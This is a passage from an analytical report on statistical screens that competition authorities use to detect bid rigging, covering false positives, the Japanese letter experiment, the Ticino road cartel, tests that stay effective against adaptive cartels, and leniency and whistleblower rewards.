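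In practice the errors won't be independent, because honest firms that buy asphalt from the same plant will submit similar bids every time, and the screen may flag all ten of their tenders. The true figure is therefore between 17% and 90%, depending on how often honest markets look suspicious for a lasting reason.

Huber and Imhof recommend a procedure of this kind, in which the authority first scores every tender, then checks whether the suspicious ones involve the same firms or the same area, and whether those firms seem to take turns winning. If the model flags more than half of the tenders in a period, they suggest that the authority might open an investigation at once. If it flags between 20% and 50%, the authority should look further. These cutoffs make sense only if the threshold for flagging a tender is 70% rather than 50%. At 50%, the lasso flags 31% of competitive tenders, so even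 a completely honest market would seem to need a closer look. At 70%, it flags 15%.

False positives also undermine a widely repeated estimate of how common bid rigging is. Fazekas and colleagues applied their model to 3.3 million contracts and concluded that firms engaged in potentially collusive behaviour had won about a third of them. The CMA cites this figure in its case for stronger action. The model gave 41% of the contracts a score above 50%, but it had wrongly flagged 43% of honest contracts when tested on unfamiliar cartels. At that error rate, it would give about as many contracts high scores even if none were rigged.

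The average score, 44%, is also close to the share of rigged contracts in the training data, 42%. A model that could not distinguish rigged contracts from honest ones would give every contract a score of about 42%. When Fazekas and colleagues expanded the training data with honest contracts from before the cartels began, the average score for the same 3.3 million contracts fell. The scores may still be useful for deciding which markets to examine first, but they can't measure how much of the market is rigged.

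### Learning from the cartels that got caught

All of these models are trained on cartels that authorities have caught, and authorities probably catch fewer than one in five. Many of those cases began with an informant or a cartel member that applied for leniency. Fazekas and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated cartels may be missing from their data.

Suppose there are 100 cartels, of which 50 are careless about their cover bids and 50 are careful. Authorities catch 18 of the careless ones and 2 of the careful ones. A model trained on these 20 recognises 90% of careless cartels and 20% of careful ones. When researchers test it on held-out cases from the same 20, it finds about 83% of them. Among the 80 uncaught cartels, it would find only 48%. Testing on held-out cases can't reveal this gap, because those cartels were caught in the same way as the training cases.

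The size of this bias depends on how the authorities found the cartels. A firm may confess because it has quarrelled with the others or has new owners, which has little to do with how its bids look. A sample of cartels exposed by informants could therefore include some that disguised their bids too carefully for a screen to detect. One of Huber and Imhof's four cartels, in the canton of St. Gallen, was found through a statistical screen, so its bids were bound to look suspicious under a model that uses similar statistics.

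Fazekas and colleagues recommend adding the results of new investigations to the training data, so that the model keeps up with changes in cartels' behaviour. If authorities also use the model to choose which markets to investigate, the new data will mostly contain the kinds of cartel it already detects. An authority could reduce this problem by also investigating a few markets at random, but that would be expensive, and most of the firms in those markets would be innocent.

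The honest examples have faults too, because they usually come from the same firms after the cartel ended, on the assumption that an investigation stops collusion. In Okinawa, Japan's competition authority investigated only the market for the largest contracts. Imhof and colleagues assumed that firms had also rigged the three markets for smaller contracts and had stopped at the same time. In one of these three markets, the model flagged 36 of the 143 tenders labelled as honest. Imhof and colleagues think that some of the bidders had gone on colluding, in which case the model had correctly flagged mislabelled tenders.

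### Firms that keep losing to the same rival

A screen that isn't trained on known cartels avoids these problems. *Recurrent losers* (Villamil and Kertész, 2026) looked for cover bidding in 200,065 contracts awarded by district offices of the Philippine public works department between 2017 and 2025. It used only the names of each tender's bidders and winner, so the method works where buyers don't publish losing prices.

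For each pair of firms that met at least three times, they calculated how often one would beat the other if every bidder in a tender had the same chance. In a tender with five bidders, each would have a one-in-five chance. They reported the pair if one firm won far more of its tenders against the other than this predicts. In the office for the first district of Isabela, two firms bid against each other in 171 tenders within three years, and one won 164 while the other won none.

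Villamil and Kertész divided the data into 564 markets, each consisting of one office during one three-year term of Congress. They found 8,728 suspicious relationships in 407 markets. In 22% of the tenders with more than one bidder, at least one loser had such a relationship with the winner. Where many of these relationships overlapped, 70% of the firms that appeared only as losers never won a competitive tender from that office. An honest firm would eventually stop paying to prepare bids that never win. A former public works official testified that losing contractors received payments called *sahod*, Filipino for "salary".

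The test's weak point is its assumption that all bidders are equally likely to win. Suppose an efficient firm wins 60% of its three-bidder tenders on merit. After 40 tenders against the same rival, it will typically have won 24. If all bidders had equal chances, the probability of winning at least that many would be about 1 in 2,000, so the test would probably flag the pair even though the firm has done nothing wrong. Villamil and Kertész considered estimating each firm's strength from its past results, but collusion may have produced those results, in which case the correction would hide the collusion.

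Without labels, the study could not calculate an accuracy rate, so it compared its results with official investigations. The public works department had referred three district offices to the competition authority for suspected bid rigging. In the latest term, two of the three ranked among the top twelve of 196 offices by share of suspicious tenders. The third was about average. This is encouraging, though three offices are too few to say much about accuracy. The method was less informative about other kinds of corruption. At three offices whose officials faced charges over kickbacks, the share of suspicious tenders was between 5% and 15%, below the average of 26% for offices with any suspicious pairs.

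The method also misses firms that collude by staying out of each other's tenders, because it only detects firms that bid in the same ones. Tenders with a single bidder were about twice as common in markets where it found no suspicious pairs as in markets where it found some.

### What authorities use

Swiss authorities have an advantage in screening because procurement offices record every bid when they open the envelopes. Huber and Imhof point out that the Swiss competition authority, where Imhof works, can collect these records without alerting the firms. The authority doesn't need cost data, which would be hard to get discreetly.

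The CMA has spent about two years developing its Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool, which searches tender data for suspicious patterns. Because the UK keeps no central record of losing bids, the CMA relies on whatever data each public body has kept. It has piloted the tool with several of them, including the Department for Education, the Ministry of Justice, and the Department for Work and Pensions. The CMA says the pilots have begun to produce leads for enforcement, but it hasn't said how many.

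The CMA's 2026 paper also describes tools in countries with better data:

| Country | Tool or data | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | BRAVA, which uses losing bids from the national procurement platform | At least 90% of classifications correct; has helped to uncover bid rigging |
| Portugal | Access to the national procurement database since 2018; a new tool, Screen-IT, is nearly finished | Cases over security services and high-voltage cables |
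| South Korea | BRIAS, which collects data from 1,042 public buyers | Ten cases in eight years, one of them over manhole covers |
| Brazil | Cérebro, which also compares the text and metadata of bids | Investigations of 14 firms in 2018 and 16 firms in 2025 |

These results show that screens can start real cases, but they are much less informative about how often the screens are wrong. Spain's 90% would be impressive for cartels absent from the training data but ordinary for further tenders from cartels already in it, and the CMA doesn't say which test produced the figure. Ten cases in eight years is few for a system as large as South Korea's.

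Germany and Ireland are preparing laws that would give their competition authorities access to procurement data. The German economics ministry has said that data on winning bidders alone is not a reliable basis for detecting collusion, which fits the weak results that Fazekas and colleagues got for unfamiliar cartels. Better data may not be enough, since Imhof and colleagues had the losing bids and were still right only about 70% of the time in Brazil, Finland and Sweden.

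The CMA wants the UK to publish the number of leads, referrals and investigations that screening produces, along with any savings, while keeping the methods secret. To judge the tool, outsiders would also need to know how many of its flags turned up no evidence of collusion.

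## How cartels respond when they are tested

Authorities keep their screens secret because they expect cartels to adapt by changing their bids to pass a screen while continuing to collude. Direct evidence of adaptation is scarce because an authority that finds a cartel normally prosecutes it without first telling the members how their bids revealed the collusion. Kawai and Nakabayashi, however, gave 107 Japanese construction firms that explanation.

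### A letter to 107 firms

The 107 were among the 240 firms that most clearly failed the near-tie tests, which compare bids that narrowly won with bids that narrowly lost. All 240 bid for work from Japan's transport ministry, which awards about 9,000 construction contracts a year, worth about 1.7 trillion yen ($17 billion). They were fairly small, with an average of 27 engineers and probably 55 to 80 employees.

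Many of the 240 firms bid against one another, so anything that affected one was likely to affect others. Kawai and Nakabayashi therefore sorted them into 26 groups whose members often bid against each other but rarely against firms from other groups. They matched the groups into 13 pairs with similar locations, kinds of work and numbers of firms, and picked one group from each pair at random to receive letters. They allowed only draws that left the two sides with similar bidding records. The 133 firms in the other groups served as controls.

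Kawai and Nakabayashi sent the letters on 12 February 2019. Each letter explained the test using the charts for Nippo, the paving company whose suspicious price gap disappeared after an investigation. It then showed the firm's own charts, noted that they resembled Nippo's from before the investigation, and listed the tenders they were based on. It also asked whether the firm knew of such methods and whether they might help it comply with competition law. About a third of the firms replied.

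The main measure, as in Nippo's case, is the price gap between two bids that almost tie on score. A second measure is the score gap between two bids that almost tie on price. Both should average zero if firms compete.

| Measure | Letter firms, before | Letter firms, after | Controls, before | Controls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price gap when scores nearly tie | 2.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
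| Score gap when prices nearly tie | −3.0% | −0.1% | −2.4% | −1.5% |

After the letters, the treated firms' price gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the control firms' gap was still clearly positive. Some decline was likely in both groups, because Kawai and Nakabayashi had chosen these firms for their extreme results, which are usually due partly to luck. The change in the control firms' gap shows roughly how much of the treated firms' decline to attribute to this selection.

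Kawai and Nakabayashi calculated how much the price gap changed in each group, then subtracted the average change among the controls from the average change among the groups that got letters. They used a randomisation test to check whether this difference could be chance. If the letters had no effect on any group, swapping which group in each pair is labelled as having received them should often produce a difference just as large. There are 2¹³, or 8,192, ways to assign the labels, and 704 of them met the requirement for similar bidding records. Only 4.8% of those, about 34 assignments, gave as large a relative fall as the real one.

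The second measure is much less convincing. It moved in the expected direction, but about 28% of the assignments produced a change at least as large. When Kawai and Nakabayashi considered both measures together, 6.4% of the assignments were more extreme than the real one, just above the usual 5% threshold. The 4.8% is also one-sided, and counting equally large changes in the other direction would roughly double it. The letters probably did change how the firms bid, but 26 groups were too few to be sure.

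### Concealment or competition

Winning bids stayed at about 95% of the reserve price and losing bids at about 97%, with no break around the time of the letters, though prices should have dropped if the firms had responded by competing. The quality of the winning proposals didn't improve either.

Losing bidders became more likely to bid above the secret reserve price, where a bid cannot win, and the increase was larger than in 96% of the alternative assignments. Such bids are a simple way to pass the test. When a price is above the reserve, the ministry records either no quality mark or the lowest possible mark, 100.

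Suppose the reserve price is 100 and the designated winner, with a quality mark of 150, bids 95. Its score, quality divided by price, is 1.58. A rival with a mark of 154 has to bid more than 97.5 to lose, so it bids 98, scores 1.57, and narrowly loses at a price 3% above the winner's. If the firms submit enough bids like this, they fail the test. If the rival bids 101 instead, its recorded score is at most 0.99, and the tender no longer counts as a near tie. The rival couldn't have matched the winner's price, because it would then have won. The designated winner could have bid low enough for the others to lose by a wide margin while staying below the reserve price, but that would have cost the cartel money.

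Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms kept colluding and concealed it, which seems the best reading of the evidence. The stable prices are the strongest evidence. Noise could hide a small fall, but prices usually fall sharply when a cartel breaks up. The extra bids above the reserve price are weaker evidence on their own, because an honest firm can misjudge a secret reserve. Still, it is hard to see why a letter about collusion would make honest firms misjudge it more often. The study relies only on the firms' bids, without any messages or confessions.

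Other firms have reacted differently to exposure. Kawai and Nakabayashi note that dealers on the NASDAQ stock exchange and banks that misreported the LIBOR interest rate changed their behaviour soon after newspapers reported on it. The Japanese letters, by contrast, were private and came from academics who could not punish anyone. The letters also cast doubt on whether a company will stop colluding once its compliance staff see a failed screen. In a firm of 60 people, whoever opened the letter may well have arranged the bids.

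### The Ticino convention

A road-building cartel in Ticino, a canton in southern Switzerland, mostly passed a well-known test, and there is no letter to explain why. The canton's road builders had colluded since the 1950s, but discipline weakened in the 1990s, and a price war in 1998 left some of them fearing bankruptcy. That December they adopted a written agreement of thirteen articles, called the convention. Its stated purpose was "to guarantee quality in execution and an appropriate price level". From January 1999 to March 2005, they rigged nearly every road contract in the canton.

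*Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) uses the text of the convention and the bids to reconstruct how the cartel worked. The owners or senior managers of the firms met every week to discuss upcoming contracts. Each bidder first had to calculate its own full bid. The members then designated a winner, normally the firm with the lightest workload, although location mattered more for jobs worth up to 500,000 francs. They also considered specialist skills and gave some preference to a firm that had already prepared a quotation for a private client. If they couldn't agree, they held a secret ballot in which the interested firms abstained.

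The members measured each firm's workload with a running total that counted large contracts at less than their full value. The first million francs of a contract counted in full, the second million at 90% and the third at 80%, so a contract worth 2.5 million added 2.3 million to the winner's total. A firm that turned down its turn without a valid reason had to wait four weeks before claiming work again.

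If a firm's own calculation was below the agreed price, it had to raise its bid. Cover bids had to rest on "justifiable cost calculations for each individual item", and no two could be for the same amount. For public contracts, some of the losing bids normally had to be good enough for the client to consider.

The Ticino firms relied on turn-taking and control of asphalt. They made no side payments of the kind that the London demolition contractors disguised with false invoices. Hot asphalt has to be laid within about an hour and a half, so a road builder needs a plant nearby. Twelve of the 17 firms jointly controlled between 60% and 80% of the canton's supply, and members promised not to sell to outsiders. A firm that broke the agreement risked losing its asphalt, and a newcomer would have had to build its own plant.

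The cartel's high prices led to its downfall. Local politicians began to suspect that the canton was paying too much, and the competition authority found that road-building prices had kept rising in Ticino in 2002 while falling in the rest of Switzerland. The members reported themselves and stopped colluding before fines for such agreements took effect in April 2005, which saved them about 30 million francs.

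Imhof and colleagues compared 183 tenders from the cartel years with 40 from the following 13 months and estimated that collusion raised prices by at least 45%, and perhaps by 90%. The 45% is an average over all bids. For the lowest bids, which determine what the buyer pays, the same method gives 56%, but the margin of error runs from roughly 10% to more than 100%. A simpler comparison implies a slightly lower overcharge of 33% to 43%, because the lowest bids were close to or above the engineers' cost estimates during the cartel and 25% to 30% below them afterwards. If the firms were in another price war during that first year, the overcharge relative to normal competition would be lower still.

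The engineers' estimates did not help expose the cartel, because the engineers had probably based them on earlier bids. After a few years, the cartel's prices looked normal.

### Why cost-based tests missed the cartel

Tests of the kind that Bajari and Ye proposed flag bids that don't follow costs, but the Ticino cartel's bids did follow costs. Firms closer to the site tended to bid lower and were more likely to submit the lowest bid. A model trained on distance and workload distinguished the lowest bid from the second lowest about 70% of the time. With information about turn-taking instead, such as how long each firm had waited since its last win, it was right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

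Imhof and colleagues applied both of Bajari and Ye's tests, conditional independence and exchangeability, to every pair of firms that had bid in enough of the same tenders. Conditional independence means that the unexplained parts of two firms' bids are unrelated, and exchangeability means that both firms' bids respond to costs in the same way.

| Pairs of firms failing | Cartel years | After the cartel |
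|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence | 17 of 103 (17%) | 4 of 47 (9%) |
| Exchangeability | 34 of 103 (33%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| At least one of the two | 47 of 103 (46%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |

All 103 pairs in the middle column were colluding, and 56 of them passed both tests. (The paper's summary gives 43, but its pair-by-pair results imply that the summary swapped the number of pairs failing one test with the number failing neither.) The other 47 failed at least one test, far more than the ten or so expected by chance, which might have made an authority suspicious. But pairs failed even more often after the cartel ended, so a failure was hardly evidence of collusion.

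The results for the later period depend heavily on how the analyst measures costs. In an earlier analysis of the same cartel, *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, Imhof (2017) measured workload differently and found that only 9% of pairs failed the exchangeability test after the cartel ended. The two analyses agree much better for the cartel years. In the earlier one, 11% of 133 colluding pairs failed the first test and 32% failed the second.

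Imhof also found a reason unrelated to costs for the first test's poor performance. The unexplained parts of two cartel members' bids tended to rise and fall together when both covered for a third, but when one of them was the designated winner, its bid was unusually low and the other's unusually high. Two of the firms met in 62 tenders. The correlation between the unexplained parts of their bids was 0.35 in the 50 tenders that both lost and −0.89 in the 12 that one of them won. Over all 62 it was −0.06, which looks like independent bidding.

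When Imhof kept only the tenders that one of the two firms had won, 24 of 35 pairs failed. But selecting tenders this way would produce some negative correlation in a competitive market too, because an honest winner's bid also tends to be low for its costs. Imhof tried the split only on the cartel years, so there are no results from honest bidding to compare it with.

### The spacing of the bids

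Screens that use only prices do much better. In *Simple Statistical Screens to Detect Bid Rigging*, Imhof (2017) calculated several of these for Ticino, including the coefficient of variation and the gap ratio.

| Period | Coefficient of variation | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1997, weak discipline | 4.8% | 3.49 |
| 1998, price war | 9.6% | 1.25 |
| January 1999–March 2005, convention | 3.4% | 4.15 |
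| April 2005–2006, after the cartel | 8.9% | 0.84 |

Both measures changed sharply when the convention began and again when it ended. The gap between the lowest and second-lowest bids was often about 5% in the cartel years and rarely below 2.5%. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2017) had combined the two measures in a method developed for another set of Swiss road tenders. That method flagged 82% of the contracts from Ticino's cartel period.

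The cartel could pass the cost-based tests but fail these because it kept the bids in a competitive order and changed the distances between them. Suppose four firms competing honestly would bid 82, 85, 90 and 96. The cartel might submit 110, 115, 116 and 118, with the firms in the same order. The coefficient of variation falls from 6.9% to 3.0%, and the gap ratio rises from 0.54 to 3.3.

Imhof also used a screen that compares pairs of firms across many tenders. It rescales the bids in each tender so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The honest bids above become 0, 0.21, 0.57 and 1, and the rigged ones become 0, 0.63, 0.75 and 1. In a competitive market, two firms will sometimes both be near 0 because both wanted the job and bid low. In Ticino this almost never happened for any of the firms during the cartel years, but it began to happen after the cartel collapsed. A large cost advantage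 could explain one firm's wide lead in the tenders it won, but it is unlikely that every firm had such an advantage whenever it won.

Ticino is an easy case for price screens, because every firm colluded on nearly every contract and no outsiders' bids obscured the pattern. Imhof also knew when the cartel had operated. An authority with data from only the cartel years would have needed another market for comparison.

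The Ticino firms evidently didn't multiply every honest bid by the same number, though doing so would have evaded all these screens. One likely reason is that the runner-up's bid would often have been too close to the chosen winner's. Officials considered references and scheduling as well as price, so a bid only 1% higher might have won. Multiplying the honest bids in the example by 1.34 would also have produced a top bid of almost 129, which might have looked suspicious to an official who knew the usual range.

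### Imitation or efficiency

Imhof and colleagues describe the cartel as deliberately mimicking competition and so evading the cost-based tests. But a cartel's bids can also look competitive without being designed to deceive, if it gives each job to the firm that can do it most cheaply. The winners will then be the same firms that would have won under competition.

The convention contains some evidence of deliberate deception. Members had to be able to justify cover bids item by item and avoid identical amounts, and both rules had little purpose except to satisfy the client. But the rules guarded against an official who read the bids for one contract, and there is no sign that the firms were thinking about statistical tests. They adopted the convention in 1998, before Bajari and Ye published their tests in 2003.

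Efficiency explains the rest fairly well. Giving work to nearby firms with spare capacity lowered its cost and left more profit to share. The order of the losing bids could have followed from the weekly routine. Every firm arrived with a bid based on its own costs, and only a firm whose bid was below the agreed price had to raise it. A distant, busy firm would already have calculated a high price and could often submit roughly that.

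The firms would probably not have left a 5% gap above so many winning bids if they had been trying to reproduce the statistics of a competitive market. The evidence therefore supports deliberate deception of buyers, but suggests that the cartel passed the cost-based tests mainly because it allocated work efficiently. This may be more worrying for authorities than imitation would be, because a cartel can pass a cost-based test without knowing it exists and has a financial reason to bid in the way that passes.

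### The price of passing

Kawai and Nakabayashi argue that adapting to one screen can make a cartel fail another, so using several screens together makes collusion harder and less profitable. Their experiment illustrates how adapting could expose a cartel, because the cartels that passed the test submitted more invalid bids above the reserve price. Such a bid has much the same effect as not bidding, and authorities already treat qualified firms that stay out of tenders as a warning sign. The effect of combined screens on collusion remains a prediction. Winning prices held steady, so passing the test doesn't seem to have reduced the cartels' profits, and the extra invalid bids would have hurt them only if authorities had also screened for those.

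Spain's road-maintenance cartel faced a similar trade-off when it moved its cover bids closer to the rest to suit the ministry's new formula. The new bids were better at steering the formula but would have been easier to detect with a price screen. With four serious bids at a 26% discount and eight cover bids at 12%, the coefficient of variation among the cartel's bids is 8.3%. If the cover bids move to 22%, it falls to 2.6%, well within the range that price screens flag.

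Imhof also expects adaptation to be risky, because firms have to communicate more to coordinate more elaborate bids, and so leave more evidence. That is plausible for a cartel that works by occasional phone calls. The extra communication would have been a small burden in Ticino, where the cartel's members already discussed every contract at a weekly meeting.

Screens can also complement each other when cartels are not trying to evade them. Aaltio, Buri and colleagues (2023) applied two methods to two large Nordic asphalt cartels. In both markets, the losing bids were close together and the winning bid stood apart. One method correctly rejected the hypothesis of competitive bidding in both markets, but the other, based on Huber and Imhof's trained models, gave a significantly higher probability of collusion in only one.

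An authority that uses several screens must decide what to do when their results differ. Suppose two screens each catch 80% of cartels and wrongly flag 10% of honest firms, and their errors are independent. If the authority investigates anyone who fails either screen, it catches 96% of cartels but also flags 19% of honest firms. If it investigates only those who fail both, it catches 64% of cartels and flags 1% of honest firms. Once cartels learn to pass the first screen, requiring both failures catches none of them. Investigating after either failure still catches 80%, but it also still flags 19% of honest firms.

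## Tests that still work when the cartel knows them

A cartel that learns how a screen works can change its bids to pass, as the Japanese firms apparently did after receiving their letters. Some screens also let a cartel use the authority's penalties to discipline its own members. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) examines which screens prevent this use of penalties, and whether any of them still limit collusion when every firm knows exactly how they work.

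In the model, the same firms compete in a long series of lowest-price sealed-bid auctions. Each firm knows its own costs and may know something about its rivals' costs. The buyer publishes every bid after each auction. On a date the firms know in advance, the authority applies a screen to the most recent bids. It investigates any firm that fails, and that firm faces an expected penalty.

### A screen that holds a cartel together

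Suppose two firms can do the work at no cost, the reserve price is 1, and money one round from now is worth 40% as much to them as money today (a discount factor of 0.4). If both bid 1, the buyer draws lots and each firm earns 0.5 a round on average. A firm that bids slightly less earns almost 1 in that round but nothing afterwards, because the other firm bids zero in every later round. Receiving 1 once is worth the same as receiving 0.6 in every round, because 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4² and so on adds up to 1. Cheating is therefore worth almost 0.6 a round, compared with 0.5 for colluding. Both firms know this, so they compete, and the price is zero.

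Now the authority announces that after the third auction it will look for sudden price changes. These are a common warning sign because they can mean a cartel has just formed or collapsed. If the winning price shifts by more than 0.1 and stays away from its old level, both firms pay a fine of 1.5. The firms agree to bid 1 in the first two auctions and 0.9 in the third, and to bid zero if anyone cheats.

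| Round | Agreed price | Gain from cheating, after lost profits | Value at that point of the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.50 |

Cheating on the cartel is no longer profitable in any round. If a firm undercuts in round 1, it starts a price war, the price falls from almost 1 to zero, and both firms fail the test. The other firm only has to compete, because the authority imposes the punishment.

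The planned price cut in round 3 prevents a firm from undercutting the others without failing the test. If the agreed price were still 1, a firm could win the contract by bidding 0.95. The change would be too small to fail the test, and the price war would come too late to count. When the agreed price is 0.9, any undercutting moves the price by more than 0.1. The firms pass the test, and the buyer pays 1, 1 and 0.9 for work it would have got at cost without the screen.

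Ortner and colleagues credit earlier models by Cyrenne and Harrington with discovering that screens can backfire in this way. Keeping the test date secret would not help. If the authority has a one-in-ten chance of running the test after each auction, a fine of about four times the contract price is enough to sustain a price of 1, and the firms no longer need the final price cut.

### What makes a test safe

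The price-break test can punish a firm for what its rivals do. Even a firm that has always bid honestly will fail if it bids against a cartel whose members start a price war. A safe test rules this out. If the test covers *M* tenders, then a competing firm must satisfy

chance of passing ≥ 1 − *G*(*M*), where *G*(*M*) falls to zero as *M* grows

This has to be true for every firm, however the other firms bid, and under all market conditions the authority considers possible. A firm is competing if each of its bids during the test period maximises its expected profit from that tender, given what it knows and how the others bid.

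A cartel can't use such a test as a threat because any member can protect itself by competing. A member that undercuts the designated winner and then competes in every later tender won't lose money on average, since it can always decline to bid. It will also almost certainly pass the test, whatever its former partners do. The test can therefore add at most *G*(*M*) times the penalty to the cartel's existing punishments. If the fear of a price war was too weak to hold the cartel together before the test was introduced, it will still be too weak.

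The member has to start competing before the test period begins, because otherwise its earlier collusive bids will count against it. A cartel may therefore still be able to exploit the test during the test period. In the two-firm example, this does little to support collusion in earlier rounds, because the profits that the firms can sustain fall by at least a fifth with each round further back. Ten rounds before the test period, they can sustain at most 11% of the maximum. Ortner, Chassang and Kawai (2025) note in the online appendix to the later version of the paper that the authority could use the whole bidding record if it gave enough weight to recent tenders. Giving old and recent bids equal weight makes it harder for a defector to clear itself.

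The main result is that, with enough data, screening with safe tests does not let firms sustain any collusion they couldn't have sustained without it. Honest firms lose very little, at most the false positive rate times the penalty. The proof assumes that winning one contract doesn't change the cost of the next. It also requires the test period to be long, but short compared with the time before it, and the penalty to grow slowly enough that the expected loss from a false positive stays small.

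If the penalty is large enough, firms that understand a safe test will almost always pass it, including those that collude. A screen that has forced cartels to lower their prices may therefore produce no more flags than one that has had no effect. The CMA wants the UK to publish the number of leads, but that number would not distinguish the two screens, so an authority would also have to look at prices.

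### Which screens are safe

Ortner and colleagues went through the best-known screens and judged whether each was safe:

| Screen | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing bids | Yes | A competing firm would raise its bids |
| Who wins near ties | Yes | For competing firms, narrow wins are down to chance |
| Conditional independence | Yes, on Bajari and Ye's assumptions | A firm that talks to nobody bids independently |
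| Exchangeability | No | Two members can respond to costs in opposite ways, so a third firm can't match both |
| Busy firms winning less often | No | A cartel can let a firm win only when it has little work |
| Coefficient of variation and gap ratio | Probably not | They judge the whole tender, so an honest bidder shares the cartel's result |
| Losing bids that ignore costs | Probably not | An honest firm's best bid against a cartel may not follow its own costs |

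The last of these tests can flag honest firms, but it is unlikely to strengthen a cartel. A firm can always pass by bidding according to its costs, even if another bid would have earned it more. Under the exchangeability test, by contrast, an honest firm that is afraid of failing may copy the cartel's bidding and compete less hard. Models trained on the coefficient of variation and similar statistics presumably have the same fault as those statistics.

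Authorities can combine safe tests. Investigating every firm that fails at least one of two safe tests is still safe. So is investigating only firms that fail both a safe test and some other screen. An authority can therefore search a large database with an unsafe screen that is easy to run, then apply a safe test to the firms it flags.

### A safe test that limits collusion

A safe test, meaning one that can't help a cartel, might not hurt it either. Ortner and colleagues therefore looked for a safe test that makes some collusion impossible, and chose one that counts how often a firm narrowly loses or ties.

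Preparing a bid costs money. One estimate for Californian road contracts puts it at between 2.2% and 3.9% of the engineer's estimate. Suppose that bidding for a £100,000 contract costs at least £2,000. A competing firm won't bid unless it expects to earn this back, so its margin if it wins must be at least £2,000. If it kept losing by less than £500, it could cut its bids by £500 and win many more contracts at little cost. The general limit on how often this can happen is

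share of tenders narrowly lost ≤ *Δ*/*κ*

where *Δ* is the size of a narrow loss and *κ* is the cost of bidding. Here the limit is 500/2,000, or 25%.

An authority could flag any firm that narrowly loses or ties in more than 40% of its tenders. The chance of wrongly flagging a competing firm could be as high as 10% with five tenders, but it is at most 4% with 20 and 0.6% with 50. A 10% chance of a heavy fine is a serious threat, so with very little data even this test could hurt honest firms or help a cartel discipline its members.

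Ortner and colleagues then considered two identical firms that collude by both bidding the reserve price. The buyer cancels any auction with one bidder, so the firms can't take turns staying out. Their bids tie every time, which fails the test. To pass, they have to separate their bids in most tenders, and since no bid can exceed the reserve price, the winning bid has to fall. This reduces the future profits that keep the firms loyal, so if they were only just patient enough to collude before, the cartel collapses.

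The "only just" condition is severe. With bidding costs of 4% of the reserve price, the proof guarantees the collapse only for discount factors from about 0.5208 to 0.5209 at best.

The test probably has more effect than this, because separate bids also mean that one firm knows it will lose today. With a discount factor of 0.6 and no bidding costs, two firms that tie at a price of 1 can each expect profits worth 1.25, more than the 1 available from cheating. If they take turns instead, the firm whose turn it is to lose gets nothing now and profits worth 0.94 later, which is less than 1, so it cheats. Firms that randomised their bids might do better than firms that take turns. Patient firms could still take turns, and many cartels are patient. If tenders come every month and firms discount profits at 10% a year, the discount factor is about 0.99. Against patient cartels, the test would mainly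 change the spacing of the bids.

### Missing bids as a possible response

Authorities that screen for bunched bids use something close to the narrow-loss test. A cartel can pass it by keeping its cover bids well above the designated winner's bid, and the winner's bid far enough below the reserve price to leave room for them. Ortner and colleagues suggest that this could explain the missing bids in Japan. In Tsuchiura, very few winning bids were close to the reserve price.

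If so, the cartel passed one safe test and failed another, the missing-bids test. But a cartel that knew both could pass both. The missing-bids test only requires that a 2% price rise would lose the firm about one in fifty of its wins, and the narrow-loss test in the example allows narrow losses in 40% of tenders.

The gap is unlikely to be an adaptation to statistical screens. It already appears in national tenders from 2001 to 2006, and Ortner and colleagues do not include Japan among their examples of countries that screen for collusion. The firms may have worried that officials would notice bids that were too similar, but there is no direct evidence of that.

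Other explanations, such as the safety margin that cover bidders like to leave, don't involve any screen. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2025) describes a cartel that kept the winning bid secret from the designated losers when it feared that they might defect. A loser that doesn't know the winner's price can't be sure of undercutting it. If the cartel only tells the losers to bid above some figure higher than the winning bid, there will be a gap between the winning bid and the rest. For the older tenders, these explanations seem at least as likely as adaptation. The letter experiment is better evidence that cartels adapt.

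### Rewards for breaking ranks

Other policies give people inside the cartel a reason to expose it, so they don't depend on what the bids look like. One is leniency, which the United States introduced in 1978 and revised in 1993. The first firm to confess can avoid criminal penalties, sometimes even after an investigation has begun, if the authority doesn't yet have hard evidence. Since 2004, that firm has also been able to pay its victims only for the damage it caused, rather than the usual three times that amount.

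Chassang and Ortner describe the result as a coordination game. Suppose a firm gains 2 if the cartel survives and pays 10 if another member confesses first. The first to confess pays nothing, and if two firms both confess, each has an even chance of being first. A firm then does better by confessing if it thinks there is more than a 29% chance that its partner will confess. Without leniency, a firm would never do better by confessing.

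The rules have to be predictable for this to work. If the authority accepts only 70% of first applicants, perhaps because it decides the others did not report promptly enough, the 29% rises to 59%. Chassang and Ortner cite Scarborough, who found that stricter American rules may have discouraged confessions in this way.

Failing a screen can bring firms closer to confessing by making each more afraid that another will confess. An office search seems to have had this effect on Aceinsa, the member of Spain's road-maintenance cartel that applied for leniency. Chassang and Ortner leave open whether an authority should reveal its suspicions, and to whom.

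Chassang and Kawai call leniency the leading source of legally usable information on cartels in the United States. This is good evidence that leniency helps convict cartels, but weaker evidence that it prevents them. Members of a cartel that is already falling apart have the least to lose by confessing, so some confessions may come from cartels that would soon have ended anyway.

Payments to informants also tempt employees to report the cartel. Employees may know about the collusion without sharing in its profits. If 60 people know about a cartel and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 45%.

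The US Justice Department paid its first antitrust reward in January 2026, six months after it set up a reward programme with the Postal Service. The programme covers criminal cases that bring in more than $1 million, according to Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Antitrust Division Pays First-Ever Whistleblower Reward* (2026). The informant received $1 million for a tip about rigged online auctions of used cars, and the auction platform eBlock agreed to pay a fine of $3.28 million. The scheme began in 2015, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower in Bid Rigging Gets DOJ’s First $1 Million Reward* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Antitrust Division Awards First $1 Million Whistleblower Payout* reports that it was still going on in November 2020, when eBlock bought one of the companies involved.

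Baker McKenzie (2026) expects the reward to intensify the race to report between companies seeking leniency and their employees. An official spoke of "a frenzy of people coming forward" even before the payment, according to Mondaq's *New DOJ Whistleblower Rewards Program Announces First Payment* (2026). One case can't show whether rewards deter cartels, and the official was promoting the programme.

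### Making cheating harder to see

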